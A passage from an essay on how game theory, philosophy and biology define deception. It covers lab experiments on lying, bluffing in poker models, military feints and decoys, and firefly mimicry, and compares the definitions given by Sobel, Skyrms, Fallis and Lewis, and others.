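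Senders who used this tactic earned an average of 362 points over the first five periods, while those who lied earlier earned 297. In equilibrium, all the tactics that senders use should earn the same. In the fifth period, receivers who had seen no lie chose a figure about 0.28 away from the message, as if there were a 28% chance of a lie. They were hardly more cautious than in the fourth period, when much less was at stake.

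Of the receivers who reached the fifth period without seeing a lie, 59% had become steadily more trusting, and 24% had become more trusting until the fourth period and then more cautious. The trusting group earned 627 points on average and the cautious group 701. Choosing 0.5 every time, without reading the messages, would have guaranteed 675, so the trusting group would have done better on average with no messages. In the one-bet game, by contrast, the bluffs left Bob's beliefs more accurate on average.

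Coarse reasoning of the kind in the two-round game can explain their trust. A receiver who thinks that human senders lie half the time in every period will think a human very unlikely to send four true messages in a row. He calculates that the sender has only a 20% chance of being human and that the next message has a 10% chance of being a lie. Ettinger and Jehiel find that the data fit a population in which three quarters of the players reason coarsely.

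They chose that proportion to match the basic version, so the fit there is weak evidence. The other versions test it better:

| Version | Share using the trick in equilibrium | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 15% | 27.5% |
| One sender in ten is a computer | 7.5% | 25% |
| Fifth period counts ten times as much | 18% | 19% |
| Game ends after the fifth period | 15% | 5% |

The coarse-reasoning model predicts that the first two changes will make no difference. It does well when there are fewer computers. When the fifth period counts more, the observed share is close to the equilibrium figure, but it fell from the basic version, whereas equilibrium theory predicts a rise. Both the model and equilibrium theory fail in the five-period game, and Ettinger and Jehiel admit that they have no good explanation. In the published version of the study, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) report that the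 trick occurred roughly 25% of the time in several variants.

Human senders who were free to lie as often as they liked lied in 46% of periods, and nearly all lied at least once. They showed little of the reluctance to lie found in earlier experiments, probably because the two sides had no common interests to protect.

In another version, Ettinger and Jehiel told receivers that human senders profited when receivers made mistakes. This made little difference in the first two rounds, when the trick earned senders 386 points, compared with 278 for other tactics. In the last three rounds, the trick earned only 285. Receivers in the basic version, who had to guess the senders' motives, showed no clear improvement over the same number of rounds.

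## The view that equilibrium bluffs and feints are deception

In Sobel's view, Ann deceives Bob every time she bets on a weak hand, even if he knows exactly how often she does it. She could have checked, and Bob would then have known that her hand was weak. Sobel compares the receiver's belief with the others that the sender could have produced, whereas Kartik and colleagues ask whether the belief follows from the sender's strategy.

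### Lies, deception, damage and bluffs

Sobel defines five terms:

- A *lie* is a message with an accepted meaning that the speaker believes to be false.
- A message is *deceptive* if it leaves the receiver's belief further from the truth than another available message would have.
- It is *damaging* if another message would have led the receiver to a response that suited him better.
- It is a *charade* if the sender would have done better with a different one had the receiver known the state.
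- A *bluff* is a charade that is also deceptive. It can be a false signal of weakness as well as of strength, because the model doesn't rank the states.

An analyst who exaggerates to investors who all see through her is lying but deceives nobody. Ann's bluff is deceptive but isn't a lie, because a bet has no accepted meaning. In the separating version of the hiring game, able workers pay for a diploma that they wouldn't need if the employer could see their ability. Getting the diploma is a charade but not a bluff, because the employer ends up with an accurate belief.

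To define "further from the truth", let t be the true state, s the message that the sender chose, and s′ an alternative that would have left t with some probability. Then s is deceptive if:

P(· | s) = k × P(· | s′) + (1 − k) × ρ

Here k is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a probability distribution that assigns zero to the true state. The belief after s is thus a blend of the belief after s′ and a completely wrong one. With two states, this means P(t | s) is lower than P(t | s′). With more than two, the true state must become less likely relative to at least one other state and more likely relative to none.

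In the one-bet game, Bob is certain that Ann's hand is weak if she checks, but gives this a probability of only 1/4 if she bets. When she bets with a weak hand, the formula holds with k = 1/4, so the bet is deceptive. It is also a charade, because Bob would call if he could see her cards, and she would lose 2 chips instead of 1. The bet therefore counts as a bluff.

It is less clear whether the bluff damages Bob. He loses 1 chip if he folds and wins 2 if he calls, whereas a check would have won him 1. At his equilibrium calling rate, he averages 1 chip against a bluff, the same as from a check. Sobel's definition of damage also assumes that the message doesn't affect the receiver's payoff, but a bet raises the stakes.

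Harm isn't part of the definition of deception. A doctor who conceals a terminal diagnosis to spare her patient deceives him, even if he is better off.

### Why mixed play is usually deceptive

Sobel argues that the equilibrium of a zero-sum game is typically deceptive if an informed sender plays a mixed strategy and the receiver sees her action. Suppose Ann sometimes bets and sometimes checks with a weak hand, so Bob has to allow for a weak hand after either action. Unless he thinks a weak hand is equally likely after a bet and after a check, one action leaves him further from the truth than the other, and Ann deceives him when she chooses that action.

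Bob knows this will happen in one deal in six. He could make himself immune by not letting her bets affect his beliefs, but that would be a mistake, because three quarters of her bets are on strong hands.

The definition excludes separating equilibria, in which the receiver always learns the truth, and equilibria in which his belief is the same after every message, since no message can then be worse than another. Ann's coin tosses in the first of Aumann and Maschler's games are of the second kind. In the third game she deceives the receiver when she draws the misleading row, because it leaves him 25% sure of the right table, while the other row would have made him 75% sure.

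Sobel adds that bluffs don't arise when both players in a zero-sum game use pure strategies. Suppose that, in the version of poker where each player receives a number from 0 to 100, Ann always bets if her number is below 10 or above 70 and otherwise checks. If she has a 5 and Bob has a 50, her bet raises his probability that she is ahead from 1/2 to 3/4. Any poker player would call this bet a bluff, but Ann's strategy is pure, so Sobel's claim implies that it isn't one if Bob's strategy is also pure.

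But a check would have convinced Bob that Ann's number was between 10 and 70, which would have ruled out the truth. The bet leaves 5 as a possibility, so it isn't deceptive by the formula. But the formula treats every wrong number as equally wrong, whereas Bob cares only whether Ann's number is higher than his. Sobel recognises that other definitions may suit states that have a natural order, and his later work supplies one that fits this case.

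### Kuhn's game when Ann never bets

Pooling can be deceptive. In one of Sobel's examples, the ablest worker could send a signal that would reveal her ability, but she is better off doing what everyone else does. The employer learns nothing, and she has deceived it. Pooling is free of deception only if the receiver would have drawn no conclusion from the messages that nobody sends.

Kuhn's three-card poker shows how much can depend on that condition. When a = 0, Ann checks every card on her first turn. Suppose she has the king and Bob has the queen. He thinks she is equally likely to have the king or the jack, both before and after she checks. Whether the check deceives him depends on what he would have believed if she had bet, but Bayes's rule doesn't determine that belief because she never bets.

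Bob's strategy supplies one. He must be ready to call a bet with the queen exactly a third of the time. If he called less often, Ann would start bluffing with the jack, and if he called more often, she would start betting the king. He is willing to randomise only if he believes a bet comes from the king with probability 3/4. A bet would therefore have raised his probability for the king from 1/2 to 3/4, which makes the check deceptive.

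If Bob has the jack instead, he folds to any bet, and an equilibrium can give him any belief about which card Ann would be betting with. Suppose he would have taken a bet as proof of the king. Then Ann deceives him by checking with the king. But if he would have thought a bet equally likely to come from the king or the queen, her check doesn't deceive him. The cards, chips and choices would be the same in both cases, so it is hard to accept that Ann deceives Bob in only one of them.

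Under the formal definition, a slow-play at a = 1/6 falls into a different class again, deception without bluffing. It is deceptive because Ann's check with the king makes Bob think she is less likely to hold that card. It isn't a bluff because it isn't a charade. If Bob could see the king, he would fold to a bet and check after a check, and Ann would win 1 chip either way.

### Whether the definition is too broad

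Whether an action is a false signal depends on the receiver's prior. Sobel uses a different baseline, so he also counts as deceptive some messages that improve the receiver's information. Suppose a doctor knows which of ten equally likely diseases a patient has and tells him only that it is one of two. The comparison with some earlier cases is:

| Action | Prior probability of the truth | After the action | After the most informative alternative | False signal? | Deceptive for Sobel? |
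|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann bets a weak hand in the one-bet game | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Ann tosses a coin to choose her row | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | No | No |
| Ann checks the king at a = 0 and Bob has the queen | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | No | Yes |
| The doctor names two diseases | 1/10 | 1/2 | 1 | No | Yes |

Many people would say that the doctor was less than frank, but not that she deceived her patient. In a passage quoted in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, the philosophers Don Fallis and Peter J. Lewis likewise deny that every failure to reveal the whole truth is deception.

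Sobel gives two reasons for not using the prior as the baseline. A receiver who ignores all messages may have a belief less accurate than the prior, and every message would then count as deceptive even though none had any effect. A receiver may also misread messages so badly that all of them leave him with a belief less accurate than the prior, and then even a well-meaning sender couldn't avoid deceiving him. Sobel thinks a sender should always have a way to avoid deception.

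Sobel's two objections to using the prior are good ones when receivers make mistakes, but neither applies in equilibrium, so neither applies to Ann and Bob. In equilibrium, a receiver who learns nothing from the messages keeps the prior. And since a receiver's possible beliefs average out to the prior, at least one message must leave the truth no less likely than before.

A better argument for his baseline comes from consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, states in its policy that leaving out information can be deceptive. *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception* (Sobel, 2023) discusses the FTC's case against Kellogg, which advertised that children who ate Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. Kellogg had a study to support the claim, but half of the children in it had shown no increase in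 attention, and only 10% had made significant gains. The FTC argued that the claim was misleading though not literally false. The obvious alternative message is a full account of the study, which Kellogg could easily have given.

The same baseline makes a speaker's honesty depend on what else she could have said. A manager who can't prove what her firm is worth doesn't deceive buyers by staying silent. Once an auditor offers to certify that value, the same silence becomes deceptive, even if buyers haven't heard of the auditor and their beliefs haven't changed. That may be a sensible rule for advertisers, who have a duty to inform their customers, but it is less convincing for a card player, who has no duty to show her opponent anything.

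### Which false beliefs do harm

In the 2023 talk, Sobel no longer looks for a single definition. A belief's distance from the truth can be measured in many ways, and he matches each measure to the kinds of decision for which a more distant belief is worse.

Take a car with faulty brakes. The mechanic could say something that would leave the owner 50% sure of the real fault, but she considers three other messages:

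| Message | Brakes (true) | Clutch | Gearbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| The available alternative | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Spreads doubt evenly | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Points towards the clutch | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Rules out the gearbox | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Spreading doubt evenly can't help the owner, whatever he has to decide. Sobel calls this *strong deception* and proves that it is the only kind of deception that is harmful whatever the preferences.

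Pointing towards the clutch could help some owners. Suppose the owner is considering a garage that can repair brakes and clutches but not gearboxes. The message raises his probability that the garage can fix the car from 75% to 80%. That might persuade him to go there, which would be the right decision. But the message can't help an owner who has to choose one part to replace and gains only if he picks the right one. This is deception by the 2020 formula, which Sobel now calls *proportional deception*.

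Even an owner who has to pick one part might benefit if the message rules out the gearbox. Suppose he would gain three times as much from fixing a faulty gearbox as from fixing faulty brakes, and almost nothing from fixing a faulty clutch. He would replace the gearbox after the alternative message, but after this one he replaces the brakes. The message still lowers the probability of the truth from 50% to 40%. Sobel shows that a lower probability of the truth is always harmful when payoffs depend on its logarithm, as in the accuracy measure by which Bob gained 0.46 bits per deal.

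If the receiver can only accept or reject something, his decision depends only on how likely he thinks accepting is to be right. This definition handles Ann's bluff with a 5 better. Bob, who has a 50, should call if her number is below his. He gives that a probability of 1/4 after her bet, but would have given it 2/3 after a check. Her number is below his, and the bet makes him think that less likely, so by this definition it deceives him.

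A receiver may still prefer messages that sometimes harm him to no messages. Suppose a client's ideal budget is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1 million, and his adviser always wants him to spend $100,000 more than the ideal. In Crawford and Sobel's model, she can credibly tell him only whether the ideal is above or below $300,000. He then spends $650,000 if she says it is above and $150,000 if she says it is below.

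If the ideal is $350,000, she truthfully says that it is above $300,000, and he overspends by $300,000. Had she lied, he would have underspent by only $200,000, so her true statement is damaging. Yet over all possible budgets, her advice reduces his typical error (the root mean square) from about $289,000 to $176,000.

For the same reason, Sobel is cautious about penalties. Heavy penalties can help consumers by forcing firms to disclose everything, but if disclosure is expensive, they may drive firms out of business and leave both firms and consumers worse off.

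### Feints that cost resources

A general who sends troops to the wrong place loses the use of them whether or not the enemy is fooled, whereas a bluff at cards loses chips only if the opponent calls. Hendricks and McAfee model this trade-off between misleading an opponent and putting resources where they are most useful. In the 1870s, for example, a group of oil producers paid for fake surveys so that Standard Oil wouldn't know where to block their 110-mile pipeline.

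An attacker divides his forces between two sites. In the main model both sites may matter to him, but Hendricks and McAfee got similar results when only one does, and that version is easier to follow. The defender begins by thinking that either site is equally likely to be the target. She then receives a report that names one of them, and she divides an equally large force. The more troops the attacker sends to a site, the more likely the report is to name it. If he sends everything to his target, the report is certain to be right. His payoff is the difference between the two sides' forces at the target:

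x − [p(x) × y + (1 − p(x)) × (1 − y)]

Here x is the share of his forces that he sends to the target, p(x) is the probability that the report names the target, and y is the share that the defender sends to whichever site the report names.

The equilibrium depends on how well the report picks up an imbalance. It is *noisy* if the probability that it names the larger force's site is less than that force's share of the total, and *revealing* if the probability is greater. Two made-up reports illustrate the difference, with a defender who is somewhat averse to risk:

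| | Noisy report | Revealing report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of naming a site that gets 75% of the attackers | 56% | 84% |
| Attackers sent to the real target | always 86% | 100% in 70% of attacks, 25% in the rest |
| Overall chance that the report is right | 68% | 75% |
| Defenders sent to the named site | 83% | 94% |
| Attacker's average advantage at the target | 0.24 | 0.06 |

(The formulas behind the table are p(x) = 1/2 + 4(x − 1/2)³ for the noisy report and p(x) = 3x² − 2x³ for the revealing one. The defender values a share y of her forces at the target at y − 0.36y².)

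With the noisy report, the attacker makes a small feint every time. Sending 14% of his troops to the other site makes the report wrong in almost a third of attacks. With the revealing report, a small feint achieves little, and a large one would fail if he always used it, because the defender would learn to assume the opposite of what the report indicates. He therefore randomises between a full attack and a feint that uses three quarters of his forces.

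Sobel classes these equilibria as deceptive, and suggests judging an action with an uncertain effect by the belief it produces on average. The two kinds of feint differ on that test. If the report is noisy and the attacker sends everything to his target, the defender gives the true target a probability of 68%. His small feint reduces this to 57% on average, which is still above her prior of 50%, so it conceals part of the truth but doesn't, on balance, move her away from it. With the revealing report, the large feint is a false signal, because she gives the true target a probability of only 33% after it, compared with 75% after a full attack.

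By Sobel's definition, a feint can draw a defender's troops to the wrong place without deceiving her. If she doesn't mind risk, then with the same revealing report the attacker feints in 59% of attacks, and the report is right exactly half the time. Her belief therefore stays at the prior whichever site the report names. Even so, in equilibrium she sends 94% of her forces to the named site. She has no reason to prefer this division to any other, but the attacker would be unwilling to randomise if she chose a different one.

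Secrecy doesn't always help the attacker. His average advantage approaches 1/2 as the report becomes useless, and falls to zero if the chance that it names a site equals the share of attackers sent there. But as the report becomes perfectly sensitive to the larger force, his advantage rises again to 1/4, because he can send barely more than half his troops to one site to produce a false report and attack elsewhere with the rest.

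Hendricks and McAfee put the Normandy landings in the noisy category, where most of the attacker's resources go to the real target. They also say that the Allies dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy, which fits that category poorly. But bombs were only part of what the Allies committed, and the plywood aircraft and inflatable tanks took few resources.

### Decoys that cancel a sensor

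In Hespanha's *Application and Value of Deception*, the defender has the secret, rather than the attacker as in the feint model. She has three units to protect two targets, and the attacker chooses one target to strike. Suppose his chance of failing is 0 if he meets no units, 40% if he meets one, 80% if he meets two and 100% if he meets all three.

If the attacker gets no information, the defender puts two units at one target and one at the other, choosing at random which target gets the pair. The attacker also chooses at random, and 60% of his attacks fail.

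Now suppose the defender can show the attacker one of her units, and he can see nothing else. She can hide everything (which Hespanha calls "no information"), show a unit at the stronger target (disclosure), or show the lone unit at the weaker one (deception). The attacker can ignore what he sees, avoid the visible unit (the naive policy), or head for it (counter-deception).

If the attacker were always naive, the defender could show the lone unit every time and stop 80% of attacks. But an attacker who expected this would head for the visible unit, and she would stop only 40%. In one equilibrium, she hides everything and he chooses a target at random. In another, she discloses or deceives with equal probability, and he is equally likely to follow the naive or the counter-deception policy. In both, 60% of attacks fail and he can't learn from a visible unit which target is weaker. Neither player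 gains from her control of the information or his access to it.

The results change when the attacker has sensors that she can influence but not control. They may miss a unit in the open or detect a hidden one. Hespanha calls sensors *trustworthy* if they are at least as likely to detect a hidden pair as a single unit in the open. Here are two examples:

| | Untrustworthy sensors | Trustworthy sensors |
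|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting one hidden unit | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of detecting one unit in the open | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of detecting two hidden units | 30% | 50% |
| Defender shows the lone unit | half the time | always |
| Attacker's policy | ignores the sensors | naive |
| Attacks that fail | 60% | 58% |

(The trustworthy case also assumes a 60% chance of detecting three hidden units.)

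With the untrustworthy sensors, the defender chooses her odds so that the lone unit is as easy to detect as the pair. It stands in the open half the time, so the attacker detects it with probability (50% + 10%) ÷ 2 = 30%. He then can't use the sensors to tell which target is weaker. With the trustworthy sensors, she can't make the lone unit as easy to detect as the pair, so he does slightly better by avoiding the target where he detects something.

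A decoy also requires the defender to split her units, which can weaken her defence. Suppose that one unit stops only 20% of attacks and two stop 60%. If the attacker had no sensors, she would put all three units at a randomly chosen target and stop half of the attacks. When the attacker has untrustworthy sensors with a 40% chance of detecting three hidden units, she keeps the units together one time in six. Otherwise she splits them and shows the lone unit. Only about 42% of attacks now fail, so the attacker benefits even from sensors that she can manipulate.

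Hespanha concludes that deception can occur in the equilibrium play of strictly rational players. This is true if "deception" means a policy of displaying the lone unit. But he also describes a deceptive move as one that makes the opponent believe in a state other than the actual one. Strangely, the decoy in the first pair of examples doesn't fit that description when the sensors are untrustworthy. The attacker thinks either target is equally likely to be the weaker one, whatever he detects. Because his belief never changes, the decoy isn't deceptive in Sobel's sense either.

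With the trustworthy sensors, the decoy is deceptive by Sobel's definition. When the attacker detects something at only one target, that target is the stronger one 60% of the time. If the defender hid all her units, the attacker would on average assign the truth a probability of 53%, and showing the lone unit lowers this to 51%. The decoy therefore deceives him when it leaves the sensors slightly useful, but not when it makes them worthless.

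## The view that deception is a misleading signal that pays the sender

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* hunt by imitating the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eating the males that respond. Biologists call this deception, although a firefly probably has no idea what the male believes. Some butterflies have wing patterns that mislead predators, and they don't plan to do this either. Natural selection produced the imitation flashes and the wing patterns because they helped the animals that had them.

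Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, which rules out deception by fireflies and butterflies. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (2019), explain how biologists and philosophers of biology have loosened both parts of that definition. The victim doesn't need to form a false belief. For example, a big bet may leave a poker player unconvinced that his opponent is strong, but doubtful enough to fold. The deceiver doesn't need to intend anything, as long as she benefits. The benefit requirement excludes signals that mislead by accident. Selection or learning will tend to preserve a misleading signal that benefits the sender.

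### Skyrms's definition applied to a bluff

The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave the most influential version of this view in his 2010 book *Signals*. He wanted a theory that would apply even to bacteria, so he refers to the probabilities of states instead of beliefs. A signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It carries misinformation, which means that it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one.
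2. The sender sends it systematically.
3. It benefits the sender at the receiver's expense.

Skyrms compares the receiver's probabilities after a signal with those before it, whereas Sobel compares them with the probabilities another message would have produced. Skyrms decides who benefits by asking how each side would have done if the receiver had known the true state.

Ann's bluff in the one-bet game meets all three conditions. It is a false signal, and she sends it with a third of her weak hands. If Bob could see her cards, he would call and win 2 chips from her, but he averages only 1 against a bluff. He knows how often she bluffs, but the definition doesn't require him to be wrong about that.

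The third condition is less clearly met, because the comparison assumes that Ann would still have bet. If she had known that Bob could see her cards, she would have checked and lost 1 chip, the same as her average loss from bluffing. This difficulty doesn't arise with the free signals Skyrms had in mind. Bluffing does benefit Ann as a policy, since her whole advantage in the game depends on it.

Fallis and Lewis accept benefits of this second kind. They also think that a signal being part of an equilibrium is a good explanation of why it persists, so by their standards the bluff is not an accident. Unlike Kartik and colleagues, they think deception should be possible in poker even if the receiver knows that the sender is deceiving them.

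Fallis and Lewis object to how Skyrms measures benefit. In one of their examples, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, and she would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth, so Skyrms would say she benefits. But she could have earned 12 by sending a signal that gave the receiver no information, so the misleading signal may just be a mistake. They also drop the requirement that the receiver loses, since people tell white lies to spare others embarrassment.

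### Ruling out a false state

Their main objection is to Skyrms's definition of misinformation, which counts any signal that raises the probability of a false state. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you turn one over. If it is empty, the probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so by Skyrms's definition you have received misinformation, even though you have only ruled out a place where the ball isn't.

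The same problem affects a game that Skyrms himself used to illustrate deception. Fallis and Lewis retell it with an imaginary species that has three equally common types of female. A female signals her type, and the male decides where they will mate. The payoffs, with the female's first, are:

| Female's type | Land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
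| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium, terrestrial and amphibious females share a signal, while aquatic females have their own. A male who receives the shared signal expects 8 from the beach and 5 from either land or water, so he chooses the beach. Every female gets 10. If he knew that a female was amphibious, he would take her to the water, where he would get 10 and she would get 2.

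Skyrms considers the shared signal deceptive because it raises the probability of the wrong type from 1/3 to 1/2. He used a variant of this game to challenge Immanuel Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible. But the shared signal changes the male's probabilities exactly as the empty cup changed yours. Godfrey-Smith (2012) similarly objects in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth," and that the females are withholding part of the truth.

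Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities as a whole less accurate. Philosophers disagree about how to measure accuracy. The logarithmic measure, by which Bob gained 0.46 bits per deal, depends only on the probability of the true state. Others, such as the Brier rule, also depend on how the remaining probability is spread over the false states. By all the proposed measures, the empty cup and the shared signal make the probabilities more accurate. When there are only two states, a signal that lowers the probability of the true one is misleading by all of these measures, so Ann's bluff still counts as misleading.

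Signals in the mating game can fail the accuracy test too. Suppose that terrestrial females send one signal with probability 7/9 and a second with probability 2/9, while amphibious females do the reverse. When an amphibious female sends the first signal, it lowers the probability that she is amphibious from 1/3 to 2/9. Fallis and Lewis argue that this is deception in equilibrium.

It is a weak example of deception that benefits the sender, though. The male goes to the beach after either signal, and the female gets 10. She would get the same without false signals if both types withheld the information by sending one shared signal. Ann, by contrast, can't earn her 1/3 of a chip without bluffing.

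### Fireflies after the males adapt

The accuracy test has an awkward consequence for the fireflies. In *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, Zack M. Davis works through an example in which a male explores a new area. It contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so he takes a flash as proof of a mate. Once predators have been imitating the flash for long enough, evolution adjusts the males' responses to its true meaning:

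| | Mate | Predator | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any flash | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| After a flash, before males adapt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After a flash, once males have adapted | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The last row follows from Bayes's rule. Mates and predators always flash and empty areas never do, so the probability of a predator after a flash is 1/6 ÷ (1/3 + 1/6) = 1/3.

The first predators to flash clearly misled the males, who became certain that no predator was there. When later predators flash, the male's probability that a predator is there doubles from 1/6 to 1/3. A mate is twice as likely as a predator both before and after the flash, so the flash only rules out an empty area. A male who is killed when he flies to the predator therefore had more accurate probabilities after the flash than before it.

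Under Skyrms's definition, the flash is still deceptive because it raises the probability of a mate when there isn't one. But the same rule made the empty cup misleading. In 2019 Fallis and Lewis concluded that once the males have adapted, the flash is merely sneaky, not deceptive, though they admitted that it seems deceptive.

Davis thinks the problem comes from treating a signal's meaning as only its effect on probabilities. Suppose someone says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times out of five and at a tree the fifth time. A child could conclude that the word means "probably a dog, possibly a tree", or that it means "dog" and the speaker sometimes lies. The model supports the first reading, on which the speaker never lies. Davis compares this to an executive who asked whether a lie is really a lie if everyone knows about it.

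He doesn't much mind whether the word "deceptive" applies to the adapted fireflies. He still sees an asymmetry between mates, who use the flash to share information, and predators, who exploit that use. He says deception needs communication as a hole needs something to be a hole in. If there is too much deception, receivers stop learning anything from the signal.

### What the receiver does with the probabilities

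The strongest objection in the comments on Davis's essay is that a receiver acts on all his probabilities, not only on the one he assigns to the truth. The commenter imagines a seeker looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Going towards it is best, going the opposite way is worst, and the other two directions are in between. The seeker knows that two thirds of witnesses want to help him and the rest want to hinder him.

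Suppose the object is in the north and a hostile witness sends the seeker south. The seeker now thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the object is in the south and a 1/3 chance that it is in the north. The probability he gives to the true location has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, yet he walks in the worst possible direction. It is hard to deny that the witness deceived him.

Another commenter imagines a population in which liars are rare. Out of every hundred people, 49 are good, 49 are evil but admit it when asked, and 2 are evil and claim to be good. You ask a stranger whether he is good, and he says yes. The probability that he is an evil liar rises from 2% to about 4%, while the probability that he is evil at all falls from 51% to about 4%. If he is in fact an evil liar, his answer has made your first estimate more accurate and your second less accurate.

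This example suggests that the accuracy test depends on how finely we divide the states. If the adapted firefly distinguishes only between "mate" and "no mate", the predator's flash lowers the probability of the true state from 2/3 to 1/3, and it misleads him by any measure. The division also matters in the version of poker with numbers up to 100. Ann's bet with a 5 rules out the numbers she would check with, so it informs Bob about her exact number even though it misleads him about whether she is ahead of his 50.

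We can avoid choosing a division by asking what the receiver expects to gain from the action that the signal concerns. Suppose a male firefly gains 4 by reaching a mate, loses 5 by reaching a predator and loses 1 by flying to an empty area. Suppose also that the seeker gets 2 for walking towards the object, 0 for walking away from it and 1 for either of the other directions. The three cases then look alike:

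| Action | Expected payoff before the signal | After the signal | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly approaches a predator | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| Seeker walks south when the object is north | 1 | 4/3 | 0 |
| Bob calls a bluff in the one-bet game | 0 | −1 | 2 |

In each case, the signal moves the receiver's estimate of an action's payoff further from the actual payoff. This explains how the flash misleads the adapted firefly without implying that he is wrong about how often predators flash. Sobel's later work similarly ties measures of deception to decisions.

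The test works best when the receiver has one action to accept or reject. In the mating game, if the female is amphibious, the shared signal makes the male's estimate of the beach more accurate and his estimate of the water less accurate. It isn't clear which of these effects should count. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation* (2019), suggests that misjudging the payoffs probably matters more to a receiver than misjudging the probabilities, but leaves the details to later work.

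### What fixes a signal's meaning

Some philosophers have tried to defend the ordinary view that predatory fireflies deceive their prey by giving the flash a meaning that can be false. A predator's flash is false if it means "I am a mate", but true if it means "I am either a mate or a predator".

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes uses of a signal that maintain it from uses that would undermine it if they became more common. He calls the second kind deceptive. With the payoffs above, males would stop responding to flashes if the probability of a predator rose from 1/6 to more than 4/15 while mates remained as common. Similarly, if Ann bluffed with more than a third of her weak hands, Bob would call every bet.

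Fallis and Lewis reply that honest signals can also undermine an arrangement. In their mating example with the 7/9 mixture, an amphibious female usually sends the signal typical of amphibious females. If she sent it more than 8/9 of the time, males would start to respond to it by choosing the water instead of the beach. Her honesty would upset the existing pattern, but it would be strange to call that honesty deceptive.

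They also reject Gregory McWhirter's proposal that a deceptive sender must use a signal differently from the rest of her population, so that receivers who know only the average use are wrong about her. This would count a player who bluffs much more often than most as deceptive, but not a population of Anns who all follow the equilibrium strategy.

Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, derive a signal's meaning from the situations where sender and receiver have the same interests. A female *Photinus* and a male who wants to mate both gain if he finds her. Her flash therefore means that the sender is a *Photinus* female ready to mate, even when a predator uses it. In the same way, the boy who cried wolf doesn't change what "wolf" means, however often he lies. This matters because in some species most alarm calls are false.

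Jonathan Birch had offered a different solution in *Propositional content in signalling systems* (2014). He takes a signal's meaning to be the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium. Skyrms and Barrett object that the nearest one may be far away. Suppose a sender uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2, and sometimes signal 2 and sometimes signal 3 in state 3. If the sender uses signal 2 less often than signal 3, the nearest separating equilibrium may be one in which signal 2 stands for state 2. Birch would then have to say that signal 2 means state 2, although the sender uses it only in state 3.

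Skyrms and Barrett also simulate how an animal might learn to lie once a signal has a meaning. They base the simulation on an experiment with wild capuchin monkeys, in which low-ranking monkeys gave false predator alarms near platforms baited with banana. These calls made nearby dominant monkeys flee about 40% of the time.

In the simulation, a sender and a receiver first learn, by trial and error, to use one signal for "predator" and another for "no predator". Each success makes them more likely to repeat the choices that led to it. Then the sender starts to get chances to profit from a false alarm. When these chances came up in a quarter of rounds, the sender usually learned to lie, and the alarm usually kept its meaning. When they were much more frequent, the lies eventually made the alarm meaningless. This supports Davis's view that deception depends on a background of honest communication,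 although the result comes from one simple model of learning.

The proposal doesn't apply to Ann's bet. The one-bet game is zero-sum, so whichever hand she has, she and Bob never want the same response. Skyrms and Barrett accept that their account assigns no meaning to a signal without a situation of common interest to take it from. The bet then can't be false in the way that the predator's flash is, even though it moves Bob's belief away from the truth and the adapted flash is harder to criticise for doing that. Birch might still give the bet the meaning "strong" by looking at a slightly different game. For example, if Ann had to pay a large enough fine for betting with a weak hand, she would bet only with a strong one.

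Fallis and Lewis (2021) changed their minds about mimicry in *Animal deception and the content of signals*. They still hold that the receiver learns something true, that it is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic. But they propose their own account of a signal's content, on which mimicry misleads the receiver and so deceives it. They also argue that earlier accounts of content, like earlier accounts of deception, misclassify some signals.

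### Deceptive signals in a fair compromise

Martínez objects to Skyrms on different grounds, arguing that a signal may meet Skyrms's definition of deception even though the two sides are cooperating. He treats the sender and the receiver as jointly building a channel that turns states into actions and serves their different needs. How well the whole channel works matters to both of them, so he thinks it is a mistake to single out one signal as manipulative.

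He uses the mating game to make this point. When terrestrial and amphibious females share a signal, the females get their best possible result. The males get theirs if the females reveal their types. Martínez also considers a compromise halfway between the two, with these average payoffs:

| Arrangement | Females | Males |
|---|---|---|
| Best for females | 10 | 8.7 |
| Halfway | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| Best for males | 4.7 | 10 |

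In the halfway arrangement, terrestrial females mate on the beach 70% of the time and on land 30%. Amphibious females mate on the beach 30% of the time and in the water 70%, and aquatic females always mate in the water. One way to arrange this is for the female to signal a place and the male to go there.

When an amphibious female signals "beach", the probability that she is amphibious falls from 33% to 30% and the probability that she is terrestrial rises from 33% to 70%. The signal benefits her, because otherwise the male would take her to the water. It is therefore deceptive by Skyrms's definition, and Martínez shows that it also fails Fallis and Lewis's accuracy test on three standard measures. Yet it is part of an arrangement that is a compromise between the two sides.

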